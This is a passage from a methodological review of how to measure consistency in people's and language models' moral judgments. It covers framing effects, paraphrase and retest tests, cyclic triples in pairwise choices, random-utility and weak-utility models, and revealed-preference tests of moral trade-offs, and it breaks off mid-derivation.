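Researchers cannot infer from a group difference how consistent any one participant is. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate from such differences how many judgments framing affects. Demaree-Cotton reasoned that if 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do so under another, the frame determines 70% of judgments and leaves 30% unaffected. Demaree-Cotton applied this method to published experiments, most of them on order effects, and found that an average of 80% of judgments were unaffected. Demaree-Cotton suggested that this is reliable enough for people to be justified, at least initially, in trusting their moral intuitions.

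McDonald and colleagues object that subtracting one group's percentage from the other's does not give the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. The difference hides variation between people, some of whom may be far more susceptible than others.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If a share a of people would accept a claim under one frame and a share b under the other, the share who would change their answer is at least the difference between a and b, and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. One of the experiments in Demaree-Cotton's review concerned a man who lies about a defect in order to sell his car. Among participants asked about a stranger buying the car first, 88% judged lying to a friend worse than lying to a stranger. Among those asked about the friend first, 66% did. These figures are consistent with 22% of people dropping this judgment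 in the other order and nobody adopting it. They are also consistent with 34% dropping it and 12% adopting it, in which case 46% would change their answer.

| Example | Share under each frame | Difference | Share of people who would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demaree-Cotton's illustration | 90% and 20% | 70 points | 70–90% |
| Lie to a friend or a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22 points | 22–46% |
| Disease problem | 72% and 22% | 50 points | 50–94% |
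| No visible effect | 50% and 50% | 0 points | 0–100% |

For the effects in Demaree-Cotton's review, at most 80% of people could have been unaffected, and that figure is exact only if everyone who was affected shifted in the same direction. Demaree-Cotton assumes this, but people sometimes shift in opposite directions. In an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, one person could save several others by shooting one. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought "you" would be obliged to shoot, while 53% thought a man called Jim would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups, the overall difference would be less than four percentage points, although each group had shifted by about 30.

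The two reviews also cover different evidence. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour rather than what is morally right, but that problem and its variants dominate the meta-analysis. Demaree-Cotton's average also leaves out comparisons with no significant effect. Including them would have raised the share unaffected.

Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that even an exact figure of 80% would be ambiguous. Frames might determine a fifth of everyone's judgments, or all the judgments of a fifth of people. Only a study that gives the same people both versions of many items can distinguish these possibilities. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

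*Fallible but improvable* measures within-person inconsistency. In the first round, participants gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of pairs. Random ratings would differ in 83% of pairs, and exact agreement on a six-point scale is a strict standard. Much of the 62% may be ordinary noise, since about half of all ratings changed in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's one-week retest.

The participants then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, another saw each pair side by side, and a third saw each pair side by side after being shown their first answers and asked whether these were consistent. Inconsistency scores fell by an average of 23% in the first group, 38% in the second and 48% in the third, though the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically significant. Noise at a constant rate would have left the average score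 unchanged, so people did become more consistent.

The first of these groups improved by 23% without any help, which matters for research on AI-assisted reflection. If researchers scored people before and after a conversation with a chatbot, without a control group, they could credit the chatbot with an improvement that came from answering twice. Showing the cases separately before the conversation and side by side afterwards would exaggerate the benefit even more.

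### Order, reflection and expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophers are less prone to framing and order effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley problems and two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident.

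Framing had a large effect on both philosophers and non-philosophers. In the first problem of this type they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

The order of the trolley problems also affected ratings. In Switch, the participant judges someone who diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In Push, someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case. The average rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of people gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, and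 45% when Push came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman interpret this as people matching their rating of Switch to the rating they just gave. If so, wanting to be consistent within a session makes people's answers depend on the order of the cases. A researcher who scored people on whether they treat the two cases alike could nearly double the result by putting Push first.

To encourage reflection, the study made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took roughly twice as long as the others, but the effects of framing and order were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the problems, said they had a stable opinion or claimed expertise in the subject. Professors who specialized in ethics showed a larger order effect than other philosophers,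 though the difference could be due to chance.

This reflection was brief and solitary, so the result does not rule out that a longer discussion would help. Later research supports the finding about expertise. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* summarizes a study in which framing affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so, and it was largest in the disease problem.

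### Whether two wordings mean the same

All these scores rely on the assumption that the two versions of an item are equivalent. McDonald and colleagues required both frames to have the same expected value, so that the same number of people would live or die on average. Two descriptions can meet this requirement and still give a reader different information.

The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". If they do, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and it is reasonable to choose it only in the first.

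Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If people read the words this way, the frame should have the same effect on the second problem as on the first, because the wording is the same. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those that people gave under the opposite frame. Philosophers who knew these experiments should also have understood that the numbers were exact, yet the effect was no smaller among them. This evidence is indirect, however, since the first problem may have changed how participants read the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that the effects might be rational in some other way.

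*Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022) argues that moral reasons may explain shifts of judgment even in classic experiments like the disease problem. Someone might think, for example, that abandoning 400 identifiable victims is a different kind of act from rescuing 200, even if the same number of people survive. The choice of words can also convey information. If a doctor quotes the survival rate rather than the death rate, a patient may take this as a sign that the doctor recommends the treatment.

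It is even more doubtful that changing who acts is a neutral rewording. Demaree-Cotton points out that people know a great deal about their own abilities, motives and likely feelings, and nothing about those of a stranger called Jim. A person who judges the two cases differently may be responding to that knowledge.

Researchers can check in several ways whether two versions of a question are equivalent before they count a changed answer as inconsistent. They can complete both descriptions, so that each says 200 people will live and 400 will die. This rules out reading "200" as "at least 200", but it also removes most of the difference between the frames. They can ask participants how many people they expect to survive under each option, and analyse separately those whose numbers differ between versions. They can also ask people who do not know the purpose of the study whether the versions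 differ in any way that matters morally.

Showing a participant both versions together lets the researcher check whether they still want to answer differently and, if so, ask why. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who saw the pairs side by side reduced 68% of their initial inconsistencies. The rest could reflect a considered view that the cases differ, but participants also left some inconsistencies in place after openly recognizing them. Without participants' reasons, researchers cannot tell from the scores which explanation applies.

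### Paraphrase tests for language models

Recent language models do well on simple paraphrase tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, May 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, once with extended reasoning on and once with it off or at a minimum. In both settings, every model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, and Qwen3.5 did so in all ten.

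Ten pairs are too few to rank the models. The confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way, and a model that would flip on a fifth of all such pairs has an 11% chance of passing all ten. Claude and DeepSeek each went from passing ten pairs to passing nine when reasoning was switched on.

Exact repeats provide a baseline here too. Madur put every scenario to each model three times in each setting, and the verdict varied on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios. At the highest rate, one or two of the 20 scenarios in the paraphrase test would be unstable even without rewording, so one flipped pair is not evidence that the rewording changed the verdict.

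High scores can also reflect an easy test. Replacing "five workers" with "five workmen" barely changes the question, so a model that passes has shown little more than retest stability. Famous cases make the test easier still. Madur notes that many of the scenarios come from well-known philosophical examples, which were almost certainly in the models' training data. A model that recognizes the transplant dilemma may give the familiar verdict however the question is phrased, then give the opposite verdict on an unfamiliar case with the same structure. Recognition seems to stabilize people's answers less, since presentation order strongly affected philosophers who knew the trolley problem.

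A harder test would use new cases and have several writers reword them independently, changing the length, the sentence structure and the order of the facts. Developers can also train a model to answer consistently despite reordering, so a model that scores well on one kind of change may not score well on others.

A good test also needs pairs that deserve different answers, because a model that replies "not permissible" to everything has perfect paraphrase invariance. Another part of Madur's study rewarded such rigidity by varying the people in a scenario and counting any difference in verdict as inconsistency. In one set, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent who stole food for children who had not eaten for two days, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. This counted against the model, although most people would think that hunger matters morally. Researchers can guard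 against this by including pairs in which one morally important fact changes. They can then take the share of true paraphrases on which the answer stays the same and subtract the share of these changed pairs on which it also stays the same. A model that never changes its answer then scores 0 instead of 100%.

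## Transitivity of pairwise moral choices

A participant can answer every repeated and reworded item the same way and still be inconsistent across items. Suppose a participant allocates kidneys by this rule: choose the patient who would gain more years of life, but if the difference is less than three years, choose the one who has waited longer. Patient A would gain 14 years and has waited one year. Patient B would gain 12 and has waited two, and Patient C would gain 10 and has waited three. The participant picks B over A and C over B, because the gains are similar and waiting time decides. Between A and C the gains differ by four years, so the participant picks A. The participant would make the same three choices if the researcher repeated or reworded the items.

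Pairwise choices form a cycle when someone chooses C over B, B over A, and A over C. Such a cycle violates transitivity, which requires that someone who ranks C above B and B above A also ranks C above A. Amos Tversky described decision rules that produce these cycles in a 1969 study of choices between gambles.

No ranking can produce a cycle. Ranking the patients means giving each one a priority score so that the participant always picks the patient with the higher score. Here C's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed A's, and A's would have to exceed C's, which is impossible. Statistical models can hide the cycle. The Bradley-Terry model fits these three choices best when all three patients have equal scores, and it then predicts that the participant will pick either patient in a pair half the time. A researcher who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that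 the participant had no clear preference between any two patients.

### Counting cyclic triples

To look for cycles, a researcher asks about every pair in a set of options and then examines every group of three, or triple. Longer cycles need no separate search, because once a participant has compared every pair, any longer cycle contains at least one cyclic triple. The number of cyclic triples, d, depends only on how often each option wins:

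d = C(n,3) − Σ a(a − 1)/2

Here n is the number of options, C(n,3) is the number of triples they form, a is the number of comparisons an option wins, and the sum runs over all options. The formula works because a transitive triple contains one option that beats the other two, while a cyclic triple contains none. An option with a wins beats both rivals in a(a − 1)/2 triples, so the sum is the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are cyclic.

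Suppose a participant compares four patients and chooses A over B and C, B over C and D, C over D, and D over A. The patients have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Four patients form four triples. In 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 of these, one patient is chosen over both others, so the number of cyclic triples, d, is 4 − 2 = 2. The cyclic triples are A, B, D and A, C, D. Two is the largest number possible with four options if participants cannot declare a tie, according to a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the formula to ties.

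Dividing d, the number of cyclic triples, by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 100%. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer still scores well above zero, averaging 50% with four options and 38% with seven, where the maximum d is 14.

The chance of having no cycles at all depends heavily on the number of options:

| Options | Pairs | Triples | Coin-tosser has no cycles | Person with a fixed ranking and 10% errors has no cycles |
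|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 38% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 12% | 55% |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.2% | 22% |

Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing among three options rarely produce cycles, so a low number of cycles in a three-option test does not prove that people have a stable ranking. With seven options, random answers almost always produce a cycle, but most people who have a fixed ranking and make occasional mistakes also produce one.

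The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone's answers are from a ranking. In the four-patient example, the participant has two cycles, the maximum, but changing one answer, to choose A over D, would remove both and give the ranking A, B, C, D. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme case, in which someone compares 102 objects numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Preferring object 0 to object 2 creates one cycle, while preferring object 0 to object 101 creates 100. The smallest number of answers that would have to be reversed to obtain a ranking is one in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside d.

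### How many cycles errors produce

A cycle in someone's answers does not prove that their underlying preferences are cyclic, because one slip can create it. Take a person who ranks A above B and B above C, and who errs on each answer independently with probability e. If the person errs only on the choice between A and C, the answers form a cycle, and the probability of this is (1 − e)²e. If they err on both of the other choices but not on this one, the answers form a cycle in the opposite direction, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is

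(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Someone with perfectly transitive preferences who errs on 10% of choices will, on average, show a cycle in 9% of triples, while someone who chooses at random will show one in 25%.

If a participant's underlying preferences are transitive and each choice has the same independent probability e of error, the expected flip rate on repeated items is 2e(1 − e), twice the expected rate of cycles in triples. A participant who flips on 18% of repeated items should therefore show cycles in about 9% of triples. Only a higher rate of cycles suggests that some underlying preferences are cyclic.

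The same model gives an estimate of how many. A person whose preferences really are cyclic will show a cycle if they make no errors or err on all three answers. If W is the retest flip rate within a session and K is the share of triples with a cycle, the share with a cyclic underlying preference is

c = (K − W/2) / (1 − 2W).

With W at 18% and K at 12%, c is about 5%. This estimate is very imprecise for a single participant because the triples share answers. With seven options, a single mistake in choosing between the best and the worst creates five cycles, while a mistake between neighbours in the ranking creates none.

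Close calls break the assumption of equal errors. Suppose the person finds A and B hard to separate, and B and C too, and errs on 20% of answers to each of these items. A and C are further apart, and the person errs on only 5% of answers. The average flip rate is then 24.5%, so the half-as-common rule predicts cycles in about 12% of triples. The actual figure is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95) = 7%.

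Errors in choices between options ranked next to each other produce a slightly different ranking rather than a cycle. If most errors are of this kind, a researcher who assumes the same error rate for every pair will expect too many cycles and could overlook real ones. Researchers can avoid this by repeating every item and estimating a separate error rate for each.

Error rates can also fall during a session. In *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008) report that people tend to begin such exercises with imprecise preferences, which become more precise with practice. Fewer cycles after a conversation with a chatbot may therefore reflect practice alone.

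Observed cycles are often no more common than errors would explain. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked 98 economics students to choose between health prospects that each combined a risk of immediate death, a number of further years of life and a number of days with migraine each week. They used two sets of three prospects and chose the values so that anyone who only counted the features on which each prospect was better would choose in a cycle. They also split the choices between the beginning and end of a class, which kept students from checking one answer against another.

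Only 6% of students gave cyclic answers in one set and 8% in the other. Error rates of 7% and 9% would be enough to produce all of these cycles. Schmidt and Stolpe did not repeat any choices, so the students' real error rate is unknown, but 7% and 9% would be low for hard choices.

Schmidt and Stolpe show that errors can produce more cycles in one direction than the other if some rankings are more popular than others. Some researchers have tried to distinguish real cycles from errors by their direction, arguing that errors should produce both directions equally often. With three options, the two possible cycles are A over B over C over A and the reverse. A single error can turn the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB into the first cycle, and ACB, CBA and BAC into the reverse. In an earlier experiment by Starmer and Sugden, 18 people's answers fitted a ranking from the first group and 59 people's fitted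 one from the second. The cycles were similarly lopsided, with three in the first direction and ten in the reverse. Schmidt and Stolpe therefore adjusted their options after a trial run until the two groups of rankings were about equally popular.

### Tests based on choice probabilities

If participants answer each item many times, a researcher can estimate the probability that they choose x over y, written P(x over y), and check whether these probabilities fit a model of transitive choice. Three such models appear in research on moral judgment.

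The weak utility model assumes that the person has one fixed ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. So if the person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they must also choose x over z at least half the time. The high-certainty model also assumes one fixed ranking but raises the minimum to 90% on every pair.

In the random utility model, a person's ranking can vary from one occasion to the next, but they always choose according to their current ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this with a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places and then picks one. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, although the totals look cyclic to the student. She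 teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks whichever place is nearer.

A person's moral priorities could vary in the same way. Someone who thinks mostly about waiting time one day, years of life another and dependents a third could show the professor's pattern when comparing three kidney patients.

The random utility model still rules out some patterns. Any ranking that places x above y and y above z also places x above z. If x ranks above y on 90% of occasions, and y ranks above z on 90%, then both must be true on at least 80% of occasions, and x must rank above z on all of those. In general,

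P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality. Researchers apply it to every triple, with the options in every order.

The models disagree about many patterns of choice, as these examples show:

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
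| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The professor's choices are in the third row. In the last row, the person follows one ranking but errs on one pair a tenth of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce this, because someone who always ranks A above B and B above C must always rank A above C. A person can therefore fail the random utility test just by making a few errors.

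With up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple always fit some mixture of rankings, but with six or more they may fit none. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober note in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) that a complete test requires 910 inequalities with six options and 87,472 with seven. For larger sets, researchers can instead use a computer to search for a mixture of rankings that reproduces the probabilities.

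A score is more convenient than a pass-or-fail test, and some researchers have invented indices of how intransitive a person is. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argue against one of these indices in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study of the same name. In the original study, 30 people chose 20 times between the two lotteries in each possible pair from a set of five. The researchers classed the 18 people who scored above 0.3 on their index as intransitive.

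The commentary objects that the index does not come from any model of how people choose, so a score of 0.3 has no specific meaning and a higher score is not necessarily stronger evidence of intransitivity. When Brown and colleagues tested the same data against explicit models, models that allow intransitive preferences best explained the choices of only seven people. A transitive model best explained the choices of fourteen, and the evidence on the other nine was inconclusive. For one participant, whose index of 0.30 barely reached the cut-off, the evidence against both transitive models was very strong. Another participant had an index of 0.42, but the random utility model explained their choices well.

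### Results from people and language models

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on people's moral choices. It tested the three models on the choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model, while the high-certainty model performed poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the random utility model, in which people are unsure of their moral priorities but have a transitive ranking each time they choose.

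The failure of the high-certainty model fits the retest results for kidney patients in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, where average stability on the controversial items was below 90%. The success of the other two models is weaker evidence than it may seem. Researchers estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so a statistical test rejects a model only when the estimates are well outside the range the model permits. Twenty-eight people are also too few to rule out a small minority with cyclic preferences.

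Research on gambles also finds little evidence of intransitive preferences. Tversky's 1969 study is the best-known evidence for them, but a later reanalysis with correct statistics found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, which the weak utility model implies. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested 107 data sets from other studies against the random utility model. Choices fell outside the model's limits in 12 of them, but only four of these violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

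Language models allow a stricter test. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, and researchers can read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities for GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They showed each model two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse, "1" or "2".

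The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. At the highest level, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Seven descriptions form 21 pairs. With six severity levels, two presentation orders and five models, there were 60 sets of choices:

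| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| Weak utility | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak test in ten of its 12 sets and the high-certainty test in six. No model passed any test in all 12 sets.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models' choices lack the structure that weighing moral values would require. On the weak test, however, the models' choices were much closer to a ranking than the pass rate of 36 out of 60 sets suggests. Random answers about seven options would pass only 0.2% of the time. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, the paper lists only one violation among the 35 triples. Across all 60 sets, 39 of 2,100 triples were cyclic, or about 2%, compared with 25% for random answers.

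The effect of presentation order is more troubling. Wasson and colleagues swapped the first and second descriptions for each model at each severity level, and this changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Some changes were drastic. At the fourth severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second from last in the other.

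Presentation order alone can produce a transitive ranking. If a researcher always shows the options in the order of a fixed list, a participant who always picks the one on the left will reproduce that list as a ranking. If the researcher randomizes the sides, the same participant's choices are effectively random and form cycles in a quarter of triples. Testing both orders, as Wasson and colleagues did, exposes the problem because the participant's ranking reverses when the order is reversed.

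These results apply to models that Wasson and colleagues queried between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before answering may choose differently.

### How averaging hides and creates cycles

The random utility results for people and language models are hard to compare because the studies handled their data differently. All 28 people passed the test, while the language models passed it in 13 of 60 sets. Wasson and colleagues tested the exact probabilities for each set of descriptions separately, so even a small violation counted. Researchers who study people have to combine many answers to estimate a probability, and combining answers can hide cycles.

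Suppose a participant chooses among A, B and C under two conditions, such as two levels of severity:

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Condition 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

The participant's choices form a cycle under each condition, in opposite directions, and fail the tests of both weak transitivity and random utility. Averaged across the two conditions, the choices pass both tests and imply the ranking A, B, C, which the participant did not follow under either condition.

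When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models passed the weak and random utility tests, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages although it had failed it in all 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match no individual set, but their table gives GPT-5.2 the same ranking at the fourth severity level. The averaged rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their individual sets.

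The four models, like most people in the 2025 study, ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. The models' agreement looks like a shared moral outlook, but the choice of descriptions may explain part of it. Human raters had judged the examples of physical harm worse than the examples of disloyalty at every severity level, so a model that responded only to severity would tend to rank them the same way.

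If a participant leans slightly towards whichever option comes first, averaging over the two presentation orders cancels the lean and gives a better estimate of their preference. Averaging over different items or different people is harder to justify, because the underlying preferences may differ.

Pooling choices across people can also create cycles. If three people have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority choices are cyclic although nobody's own preferences are, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. The weak utility model is vulnerable to this paradox because it relies on majorities. The random utility model is not, because if each person's choices fit a mixture of rankings, the average of their choices always does too.

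Neither model can detect cycles that cancel out in the group average. If half of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the reverse preferences, every average probability is 0.5. The group passes both tests, although every member's preferences are intransitive.

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) reported cyclic preferences among sets of three lotteries designed to produce them. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) objected that tests of weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality can mislead when participants have different true preferences or when some choices are more error-prone than others. The alternative is to analyze each person's three answers together. If every item is presented twice, a researcher can estimate each item's error rate and then the share of people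 with each of the eight possible preference patterns, of which six are transitive and two are cyclic.

### Forced choices and indecision

Most studies of transitivity require participants to choose one of two options. People who have no preference must still pick one, and their choices can form cycles that don't reflect their beliefs. For example, someone who considers three patients equally deserving and chooses at random between each pair will give cyclic answers a quarter of the time.

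Repeating the items does not solve this. If the person answers each item 20 times, one patient will usually win a small majority in each pair by luck, and these majorities will form a cycle about as often as single answers do. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober warn that when choice probabilities are close to one half, tests of weak stochastic transitivity on small samples can find far too many violations.

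Forced choices can also create cycles when a participant cannot compare two options. Suppose a participant is torn between Patient A, who would gain more years, and Patient B, who has more dependents. The researcher then adds Patient A+, who is identical to A but would gain one more year. If the participant values A and B equally, they will choose A+ over both, so no cycle is possible. But if they cannot compare years with dependents, they will choose A+ over A and pick at random between A+ and B and between A and B. A quarter of the time, they will choose B over A+ and A over B, which completes a cycle.

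Close calls and unresolved conflicts produce similar flip rates on a retest, but adding slightly improved versions of the options can help a researcher tell them apart. The improvement has to be noticeable, because otherwise even someone who finds A and B equal may ignore it.

A forced-choice test of transitivity also assumes that people can compare every pair and never find two options equal. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out that five options have 120 possible rankings without ties. There are 541 if ties are allowed, and 154,303 sets of transitive preferences if people may also leave some options uncompared. A participant who fails the test may still have transitive preferences that include ties or uncompared options.

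Researchers can avoid some of these problems by letting participants decline to choose. Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) note in *CurmElo* that forced choices make it hard to recognize indifference, but that people offered a middle option on a rating scale often use it to mean that they don't know. A study of moral choices would therefore do better with two extra answers, one for "equally good" and one for "I can't decide".

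Allowing ties complicates the transitivity score. Four options can form at most two cyclic triples in a forced choice, but when participants can declare ties, all four triples can be inconsistent. For example, a participant may judge A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. These judgments are contradictory if "equal" means exactly equal, but reasonable if it means "too close to separate", since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. A participant can also avoid every cycle by calling all the options equal, so studies need to report the transitivity score alongside the share of comparisons on which the participant expressed a preference.

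### Whether "better than" must be transitive

Scoring cycles as inconsistency assumes that a consistent moral view cannot contain them. Defenders of this assumption often appeal to the money pump, an argument about someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If this person owns C, they should be willing to pay a little to swap it for B, then to swap B for A, and then to swap A for C, which leaves them with C again and less money.

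The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" may itself be intransitive. Their best-known examples use a series of pains. A year of agony seems less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts for many years. That pain in turn seems less bad than one that is slightly milder again but lasts many times longer. After enough steps, the pain is only as intense as a mild headache but lasts for an immense time. If "worse than" is transitive, this headache must be worse than the year of agony. Many people accept every step but find this conclusion unbelievable.

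Temkin's explanation is that the considerations that matter in a comparison can depend on what is being compared. Duration matters a great deal when two pains are similar, but perhaps no headache, however long, can outweigh agony. The kidney rule at the start of this section has the same structure, since waiting time decides only when the gains in years are similar. In *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making*, Sulis (2025) argues more broadly against treating transitivity as a requirement of rational choice. According to Sulis, transitivity fits choices based on a single attribute, but real preferences usually involve several attributes and depend on context. Sulis also argues that researchers favour transitivity partly because it is mathematically convenient.

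The economist Robin Hanson replies to Temkin in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that moral intuitions are very noisy, since they vary with who is asked, when and how. Even if moral truth were perfectly transitive, errors would produce many intransitive intuitions, at a rate similar to what we see. Because most intuitions do fit a ranking, the best explanation of any particular cycle is that one of the intuitions is mistaken.

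Hanson cites no data on how often errors produce cycles. The low rates in Schmidt and Stolpe's experiment and the results for gambles support the argument for ordinary choices, but it is less convincing for the series of pains. Random errors should produce cycles scattered across items and participants, and a person who made such an error should often correct it on a second attempt. Temkin and Rachels describe a cycle that many people share and can reproduce at will. If it is an error, it must be a systematic one, such as an inability to imagine how bad an extremely long headache would be.

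Researchers can look for this difference by repeating all the comparisons in a cycle, then showing the participant the three answers together and asking whether any should change. A participant who slipped will usually correct an answer. If a participant keeps all three and can explain which considerations apply to each pair, they hold a view that Temkin would defend, and a researcher who lowers their consistency score is taking a side in a philosophical dispute.

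## Consistency of graded trade-offs between moral goods

Some moral conflicts allow a compromise, as when a hospital divides its budget between two groups of patients, unlike a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. If participants can choose the balance themselves, each answer shows how much of one moral good they would give up for another. Economists test whether a shopper's purchases at different prices fit a single ranking, and researchers can apply the same test to moral trade-offs.

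### From two options to a line

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can keep fighting the opposing army, which will cost many soldiers' lives on both sides. It can also bomb enemy cities, which kills civilians but brings a quicker surrender. Participants could choose either strategy or a mixture. Two of the scenarios were:

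| Scenario | Lives at risk | Soldiers saved per civilian killed | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million civilians, 6 million soldiers | 2 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| 2 | 2 million civilians, 7 million soldiers | 3.5 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

On a graph, the options in each scenario lie on a straight line, apart from rounding to the nearest million. The line works like a shopper's budget line. Its slope is the number of soldiers' lives given up to spare one civilian, and its distance from the origin depends on how many lives are at stake.

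A participant who chooses one option from a set directly reveals that they consider it at least as good as the others. A chain of such comparisons can reveal a preference indirectly. Suppose someone picks (2, 2) over (1, 4) in Scenario 1 and (1, 3) over (0, 7) in Scenario 2. Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), they have indirectly revealed that they consider (2, 2) better than (0, 7), although neither scenario offered both.

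The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions between these comparisons. If someone's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that x is at least as good as y, none of their choices may directly reveal that y is better than x. The chains rely on transitivity, as does the search for cycles in pairwise choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that economists treat GARP as a basic test of rationality because a set of choices satisfies it if and only if the person could have made them all by maximizing one utility function, which gives every option a score. A researcher can therefore check any number of choices at once without knowing the function.

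### How two choices can conflict

Suppose a participant picks (0, 6) in Scenario 1 and (1, 3) in Scenario 2. The conflict between these choices takes four steps to derive:

1. Scenario 1 also offered (1, 4), so the participant considers (0, 6) at least as good as (1, 4).
2. (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves a million more soldiers and spares as many civilians. The participant should therefore consider (0, 6) better than (1, 3).
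3. Scenario 2 also offered (0, 7), so the participant considers (1, 3) at least as good as (0, 7).
4. (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), because it saves a million more soldiers. The participant should therefore consider (1, 3) better than (0, 6), which contradicts step 2.

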